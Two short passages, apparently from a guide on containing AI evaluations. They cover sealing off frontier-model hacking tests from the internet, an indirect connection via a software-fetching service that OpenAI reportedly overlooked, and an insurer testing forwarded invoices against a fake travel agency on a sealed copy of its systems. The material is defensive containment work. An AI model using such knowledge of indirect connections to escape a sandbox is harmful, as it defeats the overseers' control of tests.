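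For hacking tests of frontier models, these conditions mostly favour containment. If agents need tools, staff can load them into the environment beforehand, then disconnect it. A service that fetches software on request is more convenient, but it keeps open the kind of indirect connection that OpenAI overlooked. Developers should connect a test to the internet only when a sealed test can't answer an important question, and then only to the addresses needed to answer it.

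The insurer should test its forwarded invoices on the sealed copy. The simulated bank there doesn't have the real bank's fraud checks, so the test won't show whether those checks would catch a payment to the fake travel agency. If the bank agrees, the insurer could send one 20-euro payment from the live payment tool to an account the insurer owns, with someone ready to cancel the transfer. If the bank refuses, the insurer should record the question in the report as untested.
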